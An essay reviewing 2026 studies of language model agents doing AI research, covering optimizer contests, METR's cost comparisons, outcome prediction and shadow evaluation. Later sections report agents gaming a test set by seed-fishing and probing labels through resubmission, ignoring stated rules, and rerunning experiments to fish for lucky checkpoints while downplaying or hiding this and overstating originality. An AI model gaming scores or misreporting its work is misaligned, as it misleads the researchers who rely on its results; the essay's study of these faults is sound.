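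Such knowledge helped only when the language model controlled a moderate share of the trials. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 percent of them, the hybrid's score worsened to 0.9902, almost the starting score. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid's lead over TPE was a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive evidence from three runs. The hybrid searched only the 14 settings, so its advantage came from choosing better within a narrow space.

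### Nine objectives that reward structural change

Seven months later another team, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), used the same script in *Auto-Research Arena* and got what looks like the opposite result. They had each search minimize a program's use of one resource, rather than its loss, while keeping the loss below 1.05 bits per byte, slightly worse than the starting program's score on their hardware. They set nine such objectives. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes on one GPU, with further limits on the other resources.

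Six harnesses ran with Claude Opus 5 and again with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. TPE, which could only adjust a fixed list of settings, appeared in the Opus 5 comparison and came last on every objective. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Objective | Starting program | TPE | Six harnesses with Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, millions | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2–17.8 |
| Training text, million tokens | 399 | 388 | 152–198 |
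| Weight updates | 761 | 753 | 267–377 |
| Training time, seconds | 600 | 510 | 210–270 |
| Arithmetic per token, million operations | 239 | 100 | 52–84 |
| Peak training memory, GiB | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Memory held per request, KiB | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1–489 |
| Time to write 512 tokens, milliseconds | 465 | 231 | 50–99 |
| Same, after a long prompt, milliseconds | 642 | 295 | 29–181 |

Chen and colleagues also convert the results into chess-style ratings, which come to 1,039 for TPE and between 1,350 and 1,729 for the agents.

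Each harness ran only once per objective, and every candidate used the same random seed, which is too little evidence to rank the agents against one another. In a separate comparison over 18 research tasks with three seeds each, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found that the leading agents differed little relative to the variation between seeds. TPE's nine last-place finishes are harder to attribute to luck. If all seven methods were equally good, the chance of a given method finishing last all nine times would be (1/7)⁹, or about one in 40 million.

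The GPT-6 Astra group's scores weaken the case for agents in general. TPE does not use a language model, so its scores can be compared with this group's too, and it beat at least one GPT-6 Astra harness on five of the nine objectives. Some of these harnesses stopped early, one after an average of 30 experiments. But Heuresis, which keeps an archive of varied designs, ran an average of 87 and still lost to TPE on four objectives. Freedom to edit the code was evidently not enough without a model and harness that used it well.

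The agents' large savings came from changes that were not in any list of settings. Some agents reduced the number of weights by storing a single transformer block and applying it eight times, with separate adjustable strengths at each depth. Some reduced memory by letting several layers share the stored information that attention looks up. Agents could also stay within the quality limit while making sacrifices that a user might not accept. The program that kept only 1 KiB per request could not store even a list of the request's 2,048 tokens, so it must have worked from a short stretch of recent text or a heavily compressed summary.

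### Training the discoveries for an hour

Chen and colleagues then tested whether the discoveries were useful outside these ten-minute contests. They gave a library of them to an agent that searched for the lowest loss, training each candidate for up to an hour. None of the 56 valid candidates in the opening round beat the starting program. In the end, 203 of 305 did, and the best lowered the score from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of weights.

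The winning design shared one table of token information between layers, used it only at certain depths, and replaced each block's usual processing step with two independent ones of half the width. These structural changes improved the standard quality metric. But the team did not run the same search without the library of stored ideas, or give TPE the same hour-long trials. The improvement may therefore owe as much to running 305 experiments with a strong model as to the library, and nobody knows how much of it better settings alone could have achieved.

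The results were worse in a stricter test, when the team retrained six of the ten-minute winners for an hour without changing them. The four chosen for training fast or using little text stayed ahead of the starting program for 42 to 51 minutes. By the end of the hour, all six had fallen behind it, with scores between 0.9365 and 0.9765. One reason was that the agents had fitted the learning-rate schedule to a short run, so in two programs the learning rate was at or near zero in less than half an hour.

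### Why the two contests disagree

The contests measured different things. In Ferreira's study, the goal was the lowest loss after five minutes of training, and the 14 settings already included much of what affects it. The best method improved the score by only 1.7 percent, and TPE improved it by 1.4 percent. Structural changes, at least of the kind Opus 4.6 proposed, could add little more. In Arena, most of the possible savings lay outside the listed settings. For example, TPE can make a network shallower or narrower, but it cannot make eight layers share one set of weights.

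The loss from a narrow search space was small for the one objective and large for the other nine. Comparisons between agents and classical optimizers therefore depend heavily on who chose the objective and how well the search space fits it. Both teams chose setups that suited the method they favoured. Ferreira's group works on classical optimizers, and Chen's group designed a benchmark to reward a broad range of ideas.

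The models also differed. Opus 5 came out in July 2026, after Ferreira's experiments, and may be better at editing training code than Opus 4.6. A clean test would run Opus 5 and TPE on the original five-minute task with perhaps ten seeds each. If Opus 5 won clearly, that would mean the earlier tie occurred because the model was too weak to find better programs outside the list, not because there were none.

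### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

A much larger project seems to show that agents go beyond tuning. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) let Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro run 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam video. According to the paper, architecture explained 94 percent of the variation in scores, and settings within an architecture the other 6 percent.

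The agents chose architectures from a list that people had written, with six pretrained networks for turning video frames into numbers, five ways of processing the sequence and four ways of summarising it. With the training options, this gives 108,000 combinations before counting the continuous settings. This is a menu like those of architecture search, though with larger and more varied items.

The 94 percent is also a fact about the menu more than about the agents. It is the ratio

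$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the architectures' average scores}}{\text{total variation}}$$

The ratio is high whenever some items on the list are much worse than others, no matter who chooses among them. One of the six networks, V-JEPA 2, was trained on video, and all of the top 100 experiments used it. The figure comes from 838 runs made after the team had fixed several bugs, and it falls to 50 percent when every architecture contributes the same number of runs. Li reports 75 percent on a second collision task, but those 31 configurations were random, so a high figure does not require an agent.

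The comparison with random search is more informative about the agents' choices. After 50 experiments, the best average precision, a measure of how well the program ranks real collisions above false alarms, was 0.985 for the agents and 0.965 for random search. But this count starts after the final bug fix, when the agents could already draw on more than 7,000 earlier experiments, while random search had none to draw on. Both scores also seem inconsistent with the paper's stated best for the whole campaign, which is lower, at 0.9245.

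The agents went beyond the original list of options at least once, when they proposed feeding the outputs of three pretrained networks into one model. The best of more than 50 variants ranked tenth.

### Letting the model write the menu

Much of the success of older architecture searches came from the search spaces people designed, so a language model might be most useful for designing one. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* tested this on 17 tasks, including medical signals, satellite data and chess positions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed a network for each task by trial and error. It then divided its best design into parts and wrote up to eight alternatives for each part, and a conventional evolutionary search looked for the best combination.

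The model's own designs beat the best published results on 10 of the 17 tasks, and the full procedure did so on 11. For seven tasks, the model did not initially know what the data represented, and it worked this out only for the chess positions, so it is very unlikely to have recalled the answers from published papers. Most of the published results came from general-purpose searches rather than specialists in each subject, which makes them easier to beat.

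The model's designs improved quickly at first, then stopped improving. The team repeated the experiments on six tasks with ten random seeds, and the evolutionary search improved the design significantly on three tasks and made no significant difference on the rest. On one of the three that improved, predicting the results of chess games, the average error fell from 36.6 to 34.6 percent.

The choice of search algorithm again mattered little, as random search did about as well as evolution within the search space the model had written. On a task with tiled photographs, random search reached 11.3 percent error in that space after 160 trials, while 1,000 trials in a broad, human-designed space of basic operations had reached 69.1 percent. Unlike in the older architecture searches, a model designed the good space, and it could do so for a new task without an expert.

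The menu could still be too narrow. For a problem about fluid flow through porous material, every alternative Sonnet wrote for the central layers kept the same basic operation, so the search could not replace it. Claude Opus 4.6 included a simpler version of the operation, and the search selected it. Weaker models sometimes failed to write a usable menu.

### Invention or recombination

Several groups have examined what agents propose when nobody gives them a list of options. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models on 36 long research tasks and described the agents as closer to "engineering optimizers" than to fully autonomous researchers. The strongest solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and new methods were rare.

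The agents that Ning and colleagues studied followed the same pattern. At least 13 percent of their trials changed the architecture, so they did more than tune settings. Their largest gain was on a small chat model, whose score on a set of test questions rose from 0.162 to 0.224. An agent noticed that the model's attention pattern forced it to use a slow routine, and switched to a pattern that allowed a faster one. Later edits used the saved time to train on more text, and one of those edits produced more than half the gain. This was good engineering, and it required connecting a fact about hardware with a decision about data. But every part was already known, and the team reports no idea as important as the transformer.

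Arena produced 32 findings, and the harnesses had accepted 20 of them as improvements during a search. Chen and colleagues note that many resemble current research but differ in detail. For instance, reusing one block at every depth goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and the separate strengths at each depth are a variation on more recent work.

The criticism that agents only recombine known ideas is weaker than it sounds, because the transformer also consisted largely of known parts. It stood out because it differed so much from the usual translation model of the time, so it makes sense to ask how far agents move from their starting point.

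Language model agents explored less widely than human researchers in Tang and Yang's (2026) study *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, which covered 219,655 ideas in 12 fields of science. Tang and Yang gave each agent five related papers and asked for something new, then converted all the texts into lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. On a scale where 0 means identical in content, the agents' ideas were 0.32 from the papers they started with, while later human papers that cited the same work were 0.41 away. The agents' ideas within a research area were also 7.5 percent less varied than human papers, and using several different language models did not fully restore the variety.

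This evidence is limited because nobody carried out the ideas, and four of the five models were small open ones. The fifth, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas of all. Part of the measured similarity may come from a model's uniform writing style. Published human papers have also been through months of experiments, which can change them greatly from the original idea. Still, the harness made a large difference. A single request to a model produced ideas at a distance of 0.27, while a harness in which several agents discuss and revise proposals reached 0.38, close to the human figure.

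Agents also seem to do better when their ideas are more varied. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) analysed 11,000 attempts at machine learning competitions and found that agents whose opening ideas covered more kinds of model won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. Stronger language models had more varied ideas, so the correlation could reflect general ability. To test this, the researchers changed one model's instructions so that it proposed ideas more similar to each other, and its results got worse. *FML-bench* (2025) likewise found that, with the same language model, harnesses that explored more widely tended to score higher.

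Variety is useful only if most of the candidates work. In Ferreira's contest, random search produced the most varied candidates, but more than half of them ran out of memory.

How people organise the agents also affects the range of ideas. Ning and colleagues grouped similar proposals and calculated the effective number of distinct ideas in each set of 200 trials. Ten agents with identical instructions produced about 41, fewer than the 62 from a single agent. When each of the ten had its own speciality, such as the optimizer or the tokenizer, the number rose to 135, and they found 16 improvements instead of 10. Some of the narrowness therefore comes from the instructions rather than the language model. But people had chosen these specialities before the search began.

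## Do language model agents make experiments cheaper or fewer?

Testing n candidates costs n times the price of one test. When agents or people do research, that price has two parts: w, the cost of planning, writing and debugging the experiment, and r, the cost of running it. The total is

$$C = n\,(w + r)$$

An agent can lower w by writing and debugging code faster, n by choosing experiments better or learning more from each one, and r by making training more efficient. How much each saving matters depends on how the budget is divided. If running experiments takes $80 of every $100, reducing the cost of code to zero saves at most $20.

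The strongest evidence is for faster coding. Agents have already turned a thousand AI papers into working code without human review, and newer models still save people time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a language model further on new data, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Because the pilot compared two models, it does not show how long people would have taken without AI. It also measured human hours, not the amount of computing used.

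Agents have also made runs cheaper, though mostly by small amounts on systems that people had already optimised. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which lets Google do about 101 runs in the time that 100 took before. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing. TTT-Discover made a routine used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The agents in Auto-Research Arena cut training time by more than half, but their fast programs fell behind the original in hour-long runs.

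### A price for human progress

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare agents with people when experiments also cost money. Let A(b) be the improvement an agent achieves with budget b, and H(b) the improvement people achieve with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget b\* at which the two are equal:

$$A(b^*) = H(b^*)$$

An agent makes more progress than people for the same money only on budgets below the horizon. Someone who can switch from the agent to people midway would do better to switch before the horizon, as soon as the next dollar would buy more progress from people.

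METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. The contest suits automated search because a full evaluation is so short that nobody needs a proxy. At $3 per GPU-hour, one timed run costs about 60 cents, not counting start-up time.

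To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. Those records took about 142 hours of work and produced a combined speedup of 9.8 percent, which is 14 to 15 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record and corrected for its tendency to underestimate, which gave about 16 hours per point. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per point, which METR rounded to $2,500.

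This price leaves out computing, because the two contestants had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The price also leaves out the work behind published ideas that contestants borrowed, so the true cost of human progress is probably higher.

METR then gave six models one long run each, starting from record 78. Each run could last up to five days, cost up to $10,000, and use up to 32 GPUs. In most runs, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost.

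All six models appeared to make progress. METR then ran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 vanished, a clear case of selection noise. The newer models' gains were real but smaller than they had first appeared. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. Their horizons were roughly $3,300 and $2,300, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were zero. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have bought a speedup of about 4 percent.

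The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and would have accepted about 70 percent of them. The acceptable changes accounted for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick was to stop training as soon as the loss first touched the target. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads the training text. GPT-5.5 found that opportunity by checking its logs to see how long each step took.

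The experiments used most of the money, but their price was not the main limit on the result. If Opus 4.8 had reached its 1.5 percent for free, its horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,750, which is what people would charge for the same progress. A much longer horizon would have required more or better ideas. Cheaper runs would have helped a little, because the newer models kept finding small gains as they spent more, but each further gain of the same size took about twice the budget.

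The horizons depend heavily on the human price per percentage point, which METR calls very uncertain. At $1,000, they shrink to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, and at $10,000 they grow to $14,400 and $9,400. The measure covers only agents working alone, but a person working with an agent may do better than either would alone. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which left fewer for the next agent to find. METR also could not tell whether the developers had trained their models on this contest. It had discarded some earlier runs from record 12 because the models had memorized later records.

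Newer models would probably do better. METR now tests models on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the contest with extra constraints. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of Mythos 5.2's result on that test.

### Why a second run finds less

If $1,000 spent on an agent buys more than $1,000 spent on a person, it may seem that a laboratory should simply run the agent again and again. Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, explain why this fails by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually reach every apple, but an agent can reach only those on the lower part of the tree, a share λ of the total. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples, then the share still unpicked is

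$$\lambda\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The agent's work reduces only the number of apples left within its reach. Suppose it can reach 30 percent of the crop, and each run picks nine-tenths of the apples still within reach. The first run yields 27 percent of the crop, leaving 3 percent within reach. The second yields 2.7 percent, and no number of further runs can bring the total above 30 percent.

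The model also gives the point at which to switch to people. If a dollar spent on the agent searches k times as fast as a dollar spent on people, a laboratory should stop the agent once it has picked this share of the apples within its reach:

$$1 - \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda\,(k-1)}$$

With λ at 30 percent and k at 10, this comes to about 74 percent. A stronger model reaches higher, so each new generation brings a burst of progress that then fades. In this simple version, agents do not speed up the human work that follows.

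Karpathy's first long run of autoresearch is consistent with this. Over about two days, his agent tried some 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's performance by around 11 percent. Many were adjustments to constants that Karpathy had missed when tuning by hand. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of what agents could contribute to solving such problems in March 2026 range from a week to a month of professional work.

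They expect pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, to be harder for agents than work on prompts or harnesses, because testing whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive. Yet the equation treats progress as a matter of search effort and has no term for the cost of experiments, and they name scarce computing as a bottleneck it leaves out. The equation therefore does not separate changes that are out of an agent's reach because it would never think of them from those that are out of reach because nobody can afford to test them.

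### Predicting results without running experiments

A researcher who could predict which experiments would fail could skip them. Bayesian optimization does something similar when its statistical model predicts the loss of untried settings, but those settings must be expressed as numbers. A language model can read a description of any change to the code.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions on 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 GPU-hours. The experiments covered pretraining, later training for mathematics and programming, and the speed of finished models. Claude Opus 5 read the starting program and a proposed change, then predicted the gain from the change. In some tests it also received records of earlier experiments from the same project or from others.

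Two simple baselines used the same records. One took the median gain of the most similar past changes. The other, ridge regression, fitted a weighted sum of each change's features. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains. Its two columns cover different sets of five projects, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Method | Records from the same project | Records only from other projects |
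|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Most similar past changes | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Within a project, language models using only general knowledge did slightly worse than the simple baselines, which had real results. Stronger models and longer reasoning did not make up for missing records. Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one pretraining project, and the weakest model with records ranked changes better than the strongest without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

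General knowledge mattered more when the records came from other projects. In one case, the proposed change was a variant of the Muon optimizer. The variant had usually helped in those projects, so the lookup method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But this project's starting program already used Muon, and the variant made the score 0.036 worse. Opus 5, without any records, predicted that it would make the score 0.035 worse.

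To test whether the predictions would save experiments, Wang and colleagues had each method choose three changes from batches of 16. In the programming project, the best of three random picks fell an average of 4.16 percentage points short of the best change in the batch. With Opus 5 choosing, the shortfall was 2.20 points without records and 0.83 with them. But the lookup method chose better than Opus 5 on the speed of finished models.

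Some of these gains are too small to matter. In the pretraining project used to compare the 13 language models, random picks fell short by 0.0132 bits per byte, Opus 5 alone by 0.0028 and Opus 5 with records by 0.0007. Retraining the same starting program with a different random seed changed its score by about 0.005, so the best change in a batch may have come first partly by luck. Opus 5 clearly avoided bad experiments, but adding the records improved the result by less than a new seed changed the score.

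Sixteen predictions cost about $6, while a typical experiment cost $127, so running three experiments instead of 16 saved about $1,650. The full collection of records would cost far more, roughly $516,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, although a laboratory that has kept its old results already has something similar.

The pretraining experiments used models with at most about 190 million weights. At that size, a good prediction replaces a small test, but the laboratory still has to find out whether the change works in a large model. Predictions could help with that too if laboratories kept records of large runs, but there are few such runs because they are expensive.

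### Nine agents and one score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave agents a problem with fast experiments and an automatic score. The task was to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one that makes mistakes. It is a small-scale version of a problem in AI safety, how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

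$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model were right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent with correct labels, a score of 0.5 would mean 70 percent accuracy.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for judging which of two chat replies is better, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees. If each researcher worked seven eight-hour days, their time at METR's $150 an hour would have cost $16,800, so the agents got a much better score for a similar amount of money. However, the researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

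The agents ran many experiments. Each training run took less than two hours, and they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. But they learned more from each run than a blind search would. When training failed, an agent could read in the logs that the updates had grown out of control, correct a setting and try again, whereas an evolutionary search would have received only a bad score. Agents without a prescribed workflow also tended to check an idea with a quick test before starting full training. These last observations come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full scale.

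Unlimited scoring also let the agents cheat. Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and built on it. Others changed a single answer, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, so 0.97 probably overestimates performance on new data. Capping submissions stopped the cheating only when the cap was extremely low, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

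Outside the original setting the results were mixed. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems after some retuning. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on programming, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor there. The team also tried one of the leading methods, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the large model's judgments well enough, and they tried only one simple way to do it. For now the production result resembles VeLO's, in that a large gain in small tests mostly disappeared in a realistic one.

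In August 2026 Anthropic reported a more successful follow-up, in which its automated researchers found fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. The best fixes also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 20 percent for human safety researchers. The agents could test and revise their methods repeatedly, while the people had at most eight hours, so part of the difference may come from the number of tests. A factor of 4.7 is also much smaller than the factor of more than 10,000 between Lion's test runs and its final training jobs.

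Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in such research is moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. They seem right about this kind of problem. The team put considerable effort into removing shortcuts from the data, and the agents still found ones that none of the researchers had predicted.

### Proofs that a computer can check

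Mathematics shows what agents can do when checking is exact and takes little effort. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run.

A proof checker is a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules. It can thus reject any number of failed attempts without ever passing one through luck, provided people have stated the theorem correctly. Machine learning experiments give no such guarantee. Suppose a share p of candidates are real improvements and the test accepts all of those, along with a share q of the others. Among accepted candidates, the share that are real is

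$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If one candidate in a thousand is a real improvement and the test wrongly accepts 5 percent of the rest, only about 2 percent of accepted candidates are real. Generating more candidates does not change that share. A proof checker accepts essentially no false proofs, so the proofs it accepts are real, however rarely the agent succeeds. A proof also needs no second test at a larger scale, whereas an improvement in a small model may disappear in a larger one.

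Being able to check answers easily helps in training models as well as in using them. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can use the results as rewards in training. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

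Evaluation is therefore still a serious constraint on automated research, especially in pretraining, where a reliable test of a change can cost millions of dollars. Even so, AI has sped up work at a leading laboratory. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where evaluation is easiest.

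## Do language model agents supply the missing judgment?

When agents tuned a training script or proved a theorem, people had already chosen the goal, and a program could check the result. Research judgment matters most when neither is true. It includes choosing a question worth answering, designing a test that would settle it, interpreting the results honestly, and abandoning an approach that has failed. An agent may have some of these skills and lack others. It might run a careful comparison that interests nobody, or pick a good question and give up on it because of a bug.

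These skills are hard to test because no program can score them directly, and peer review is a noisy substitute. In August 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published results from another method, which they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a paper that researchers have written but not yet made public. It writes its own paper on that question, and the same researchers grade it. The agent cannot look up their answer, and the researchers know the question far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

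### Two questions, six days

The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In the first, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others investigated whether a language model's personality consists of separate traits that people can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The second, led by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, concerned networks such as TabPFN, which predict missing labels in a table. These networks become less accurate when new data differ from the data they started with, and people may not notice because the correct labels are not yet known. The agent had to design an alarm for this loss of accuracy that used a property specific to these networks.

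Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for GPUs, and web access. It could start other agents to help, check its remaining time and budget, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable paper.

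The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders thought that the opening hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas. They still rejected both papers firmly:

| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for table networks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
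| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The main problem with the personality paper was weak evidence. The agent trained a model on text that showed a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list of typically cheerful ones. A model could score well just by copying the vocabulary. David Africa, who graded the paper, called the measure weak and potentially circular. The agent had also picked its five main traits by hand, and Africa noted that the results did not extend to a set of ten.

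In the other project, the agent tried six signals from inside the network. None beat methods that ignore the network's internals, and the agent concluded that no internal signal would help. Nguyen, who graded this paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the network's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the alarm essentially repeated published methods.

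### Five recurring faults

Kirgis and colleagues studied the agents' logs to find out why competent engineering had produced poor papers. One reason was that the agents misjudged how much evidence a publishable claim needs. They tested ambitious ideas on small, handmade or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas after the first bad results. The personality agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods, but when the first showed some encouraging results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

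The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers spotted many of the weaknesses that the human graders later described, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when a good researcher might have designed a stronger experiment or reframed the question. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. This was partly because the reviews listed serious objections among many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

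Neither agent started over. The table agent rejected all six of its approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction in the more than 100 hours that remained. It could have asked a helper with an empty memory to take a fresh look, but the agents rarely used helpers this way.

The last two faults were poor use of resources and failure to follow instructions. The agents spent only about 35 to 40 percent of their model credit, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. They acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which alone would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review. *InnovatorBench* also found impatience and poor resource management in older models such as GPT-5, so these faults have persisted across at least one model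 generation.

The team then repeated the table project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and set the agent to resume whenever it stopped early. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The team judged that the agent's experiments were again too small and that it contributed nothing new. It did find a dataset with real changes to test its alarm on, which the earlier agent had mostly failed to do.

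### What two rejections can establish

Two papers are a very small sample. If an agent writes an acceptable paper with probability p, the chance that graders reject two in a row is

$$(1-p)^2$$

Before the experiment, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance of acceptance, with a median of 30 percent. At that rate, two rejections would happen 49 percent of the time. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail twice in a quarter of such tests. The scores alone are therefore weak evidence of how often agents succeed. The logs are better evidence, because similar faults appeared with both questions and both models.

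The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a comment meant to stay out of the formal review, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one, an objection that a blind reviewer could not have made. But the AI reviewers, which had no paper of their own to defend, made many of the same criticisms. Kirgis and colleagues also published the reviews and logs for others to check, except for material about the paper that was still unpublished.

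Some members of the core team disclose as a possible bias that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Their coauthors disagree about whether the failures show a lack of creativity, faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early belief. The task may also have encouraged the weak negative findings, since it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had failed to answer the question.

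According to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese repost of a *Nature* news story, one outside expert objected that the system had too few guardrails and thought a stricter harness would solve some of the problems. Kapoor's team replied that they were still improving it and would keep testing. After their pilot runs, the team had already asked Claude Fable 5 to fix the harness, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems.

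They gave a similar answer to the complaint that six days is short compared with the months the original authors spent. The agents left much of their budget unused, and the graders objected to the choice of experiments more than to their number. This answer is convincing for the two Opus 4.8 runs but less so for the repeat, which ran out of money.

### Trying to match a human discovery

Open-ended work can be scored automatically if people have already made a discovery to compare it with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method published in January 2026 in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO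 paper or had internet access, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $9,000 at $3 an hour.

Sol did better than Fable 5, but neither came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, but it also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even this gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had learned in training.

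Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues mention, so its result may understate what an unrestricted model could do.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs, so that picking the best run could make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both agents also presented their methods as more original than they were. A researcher would have to check every result before using it, which would take up some of the time the agent had saved.

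### Why the same model reported honestly elsewhere

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved better in the shadow evaluation, where it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The Opus 4.8 agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. Their helpers invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

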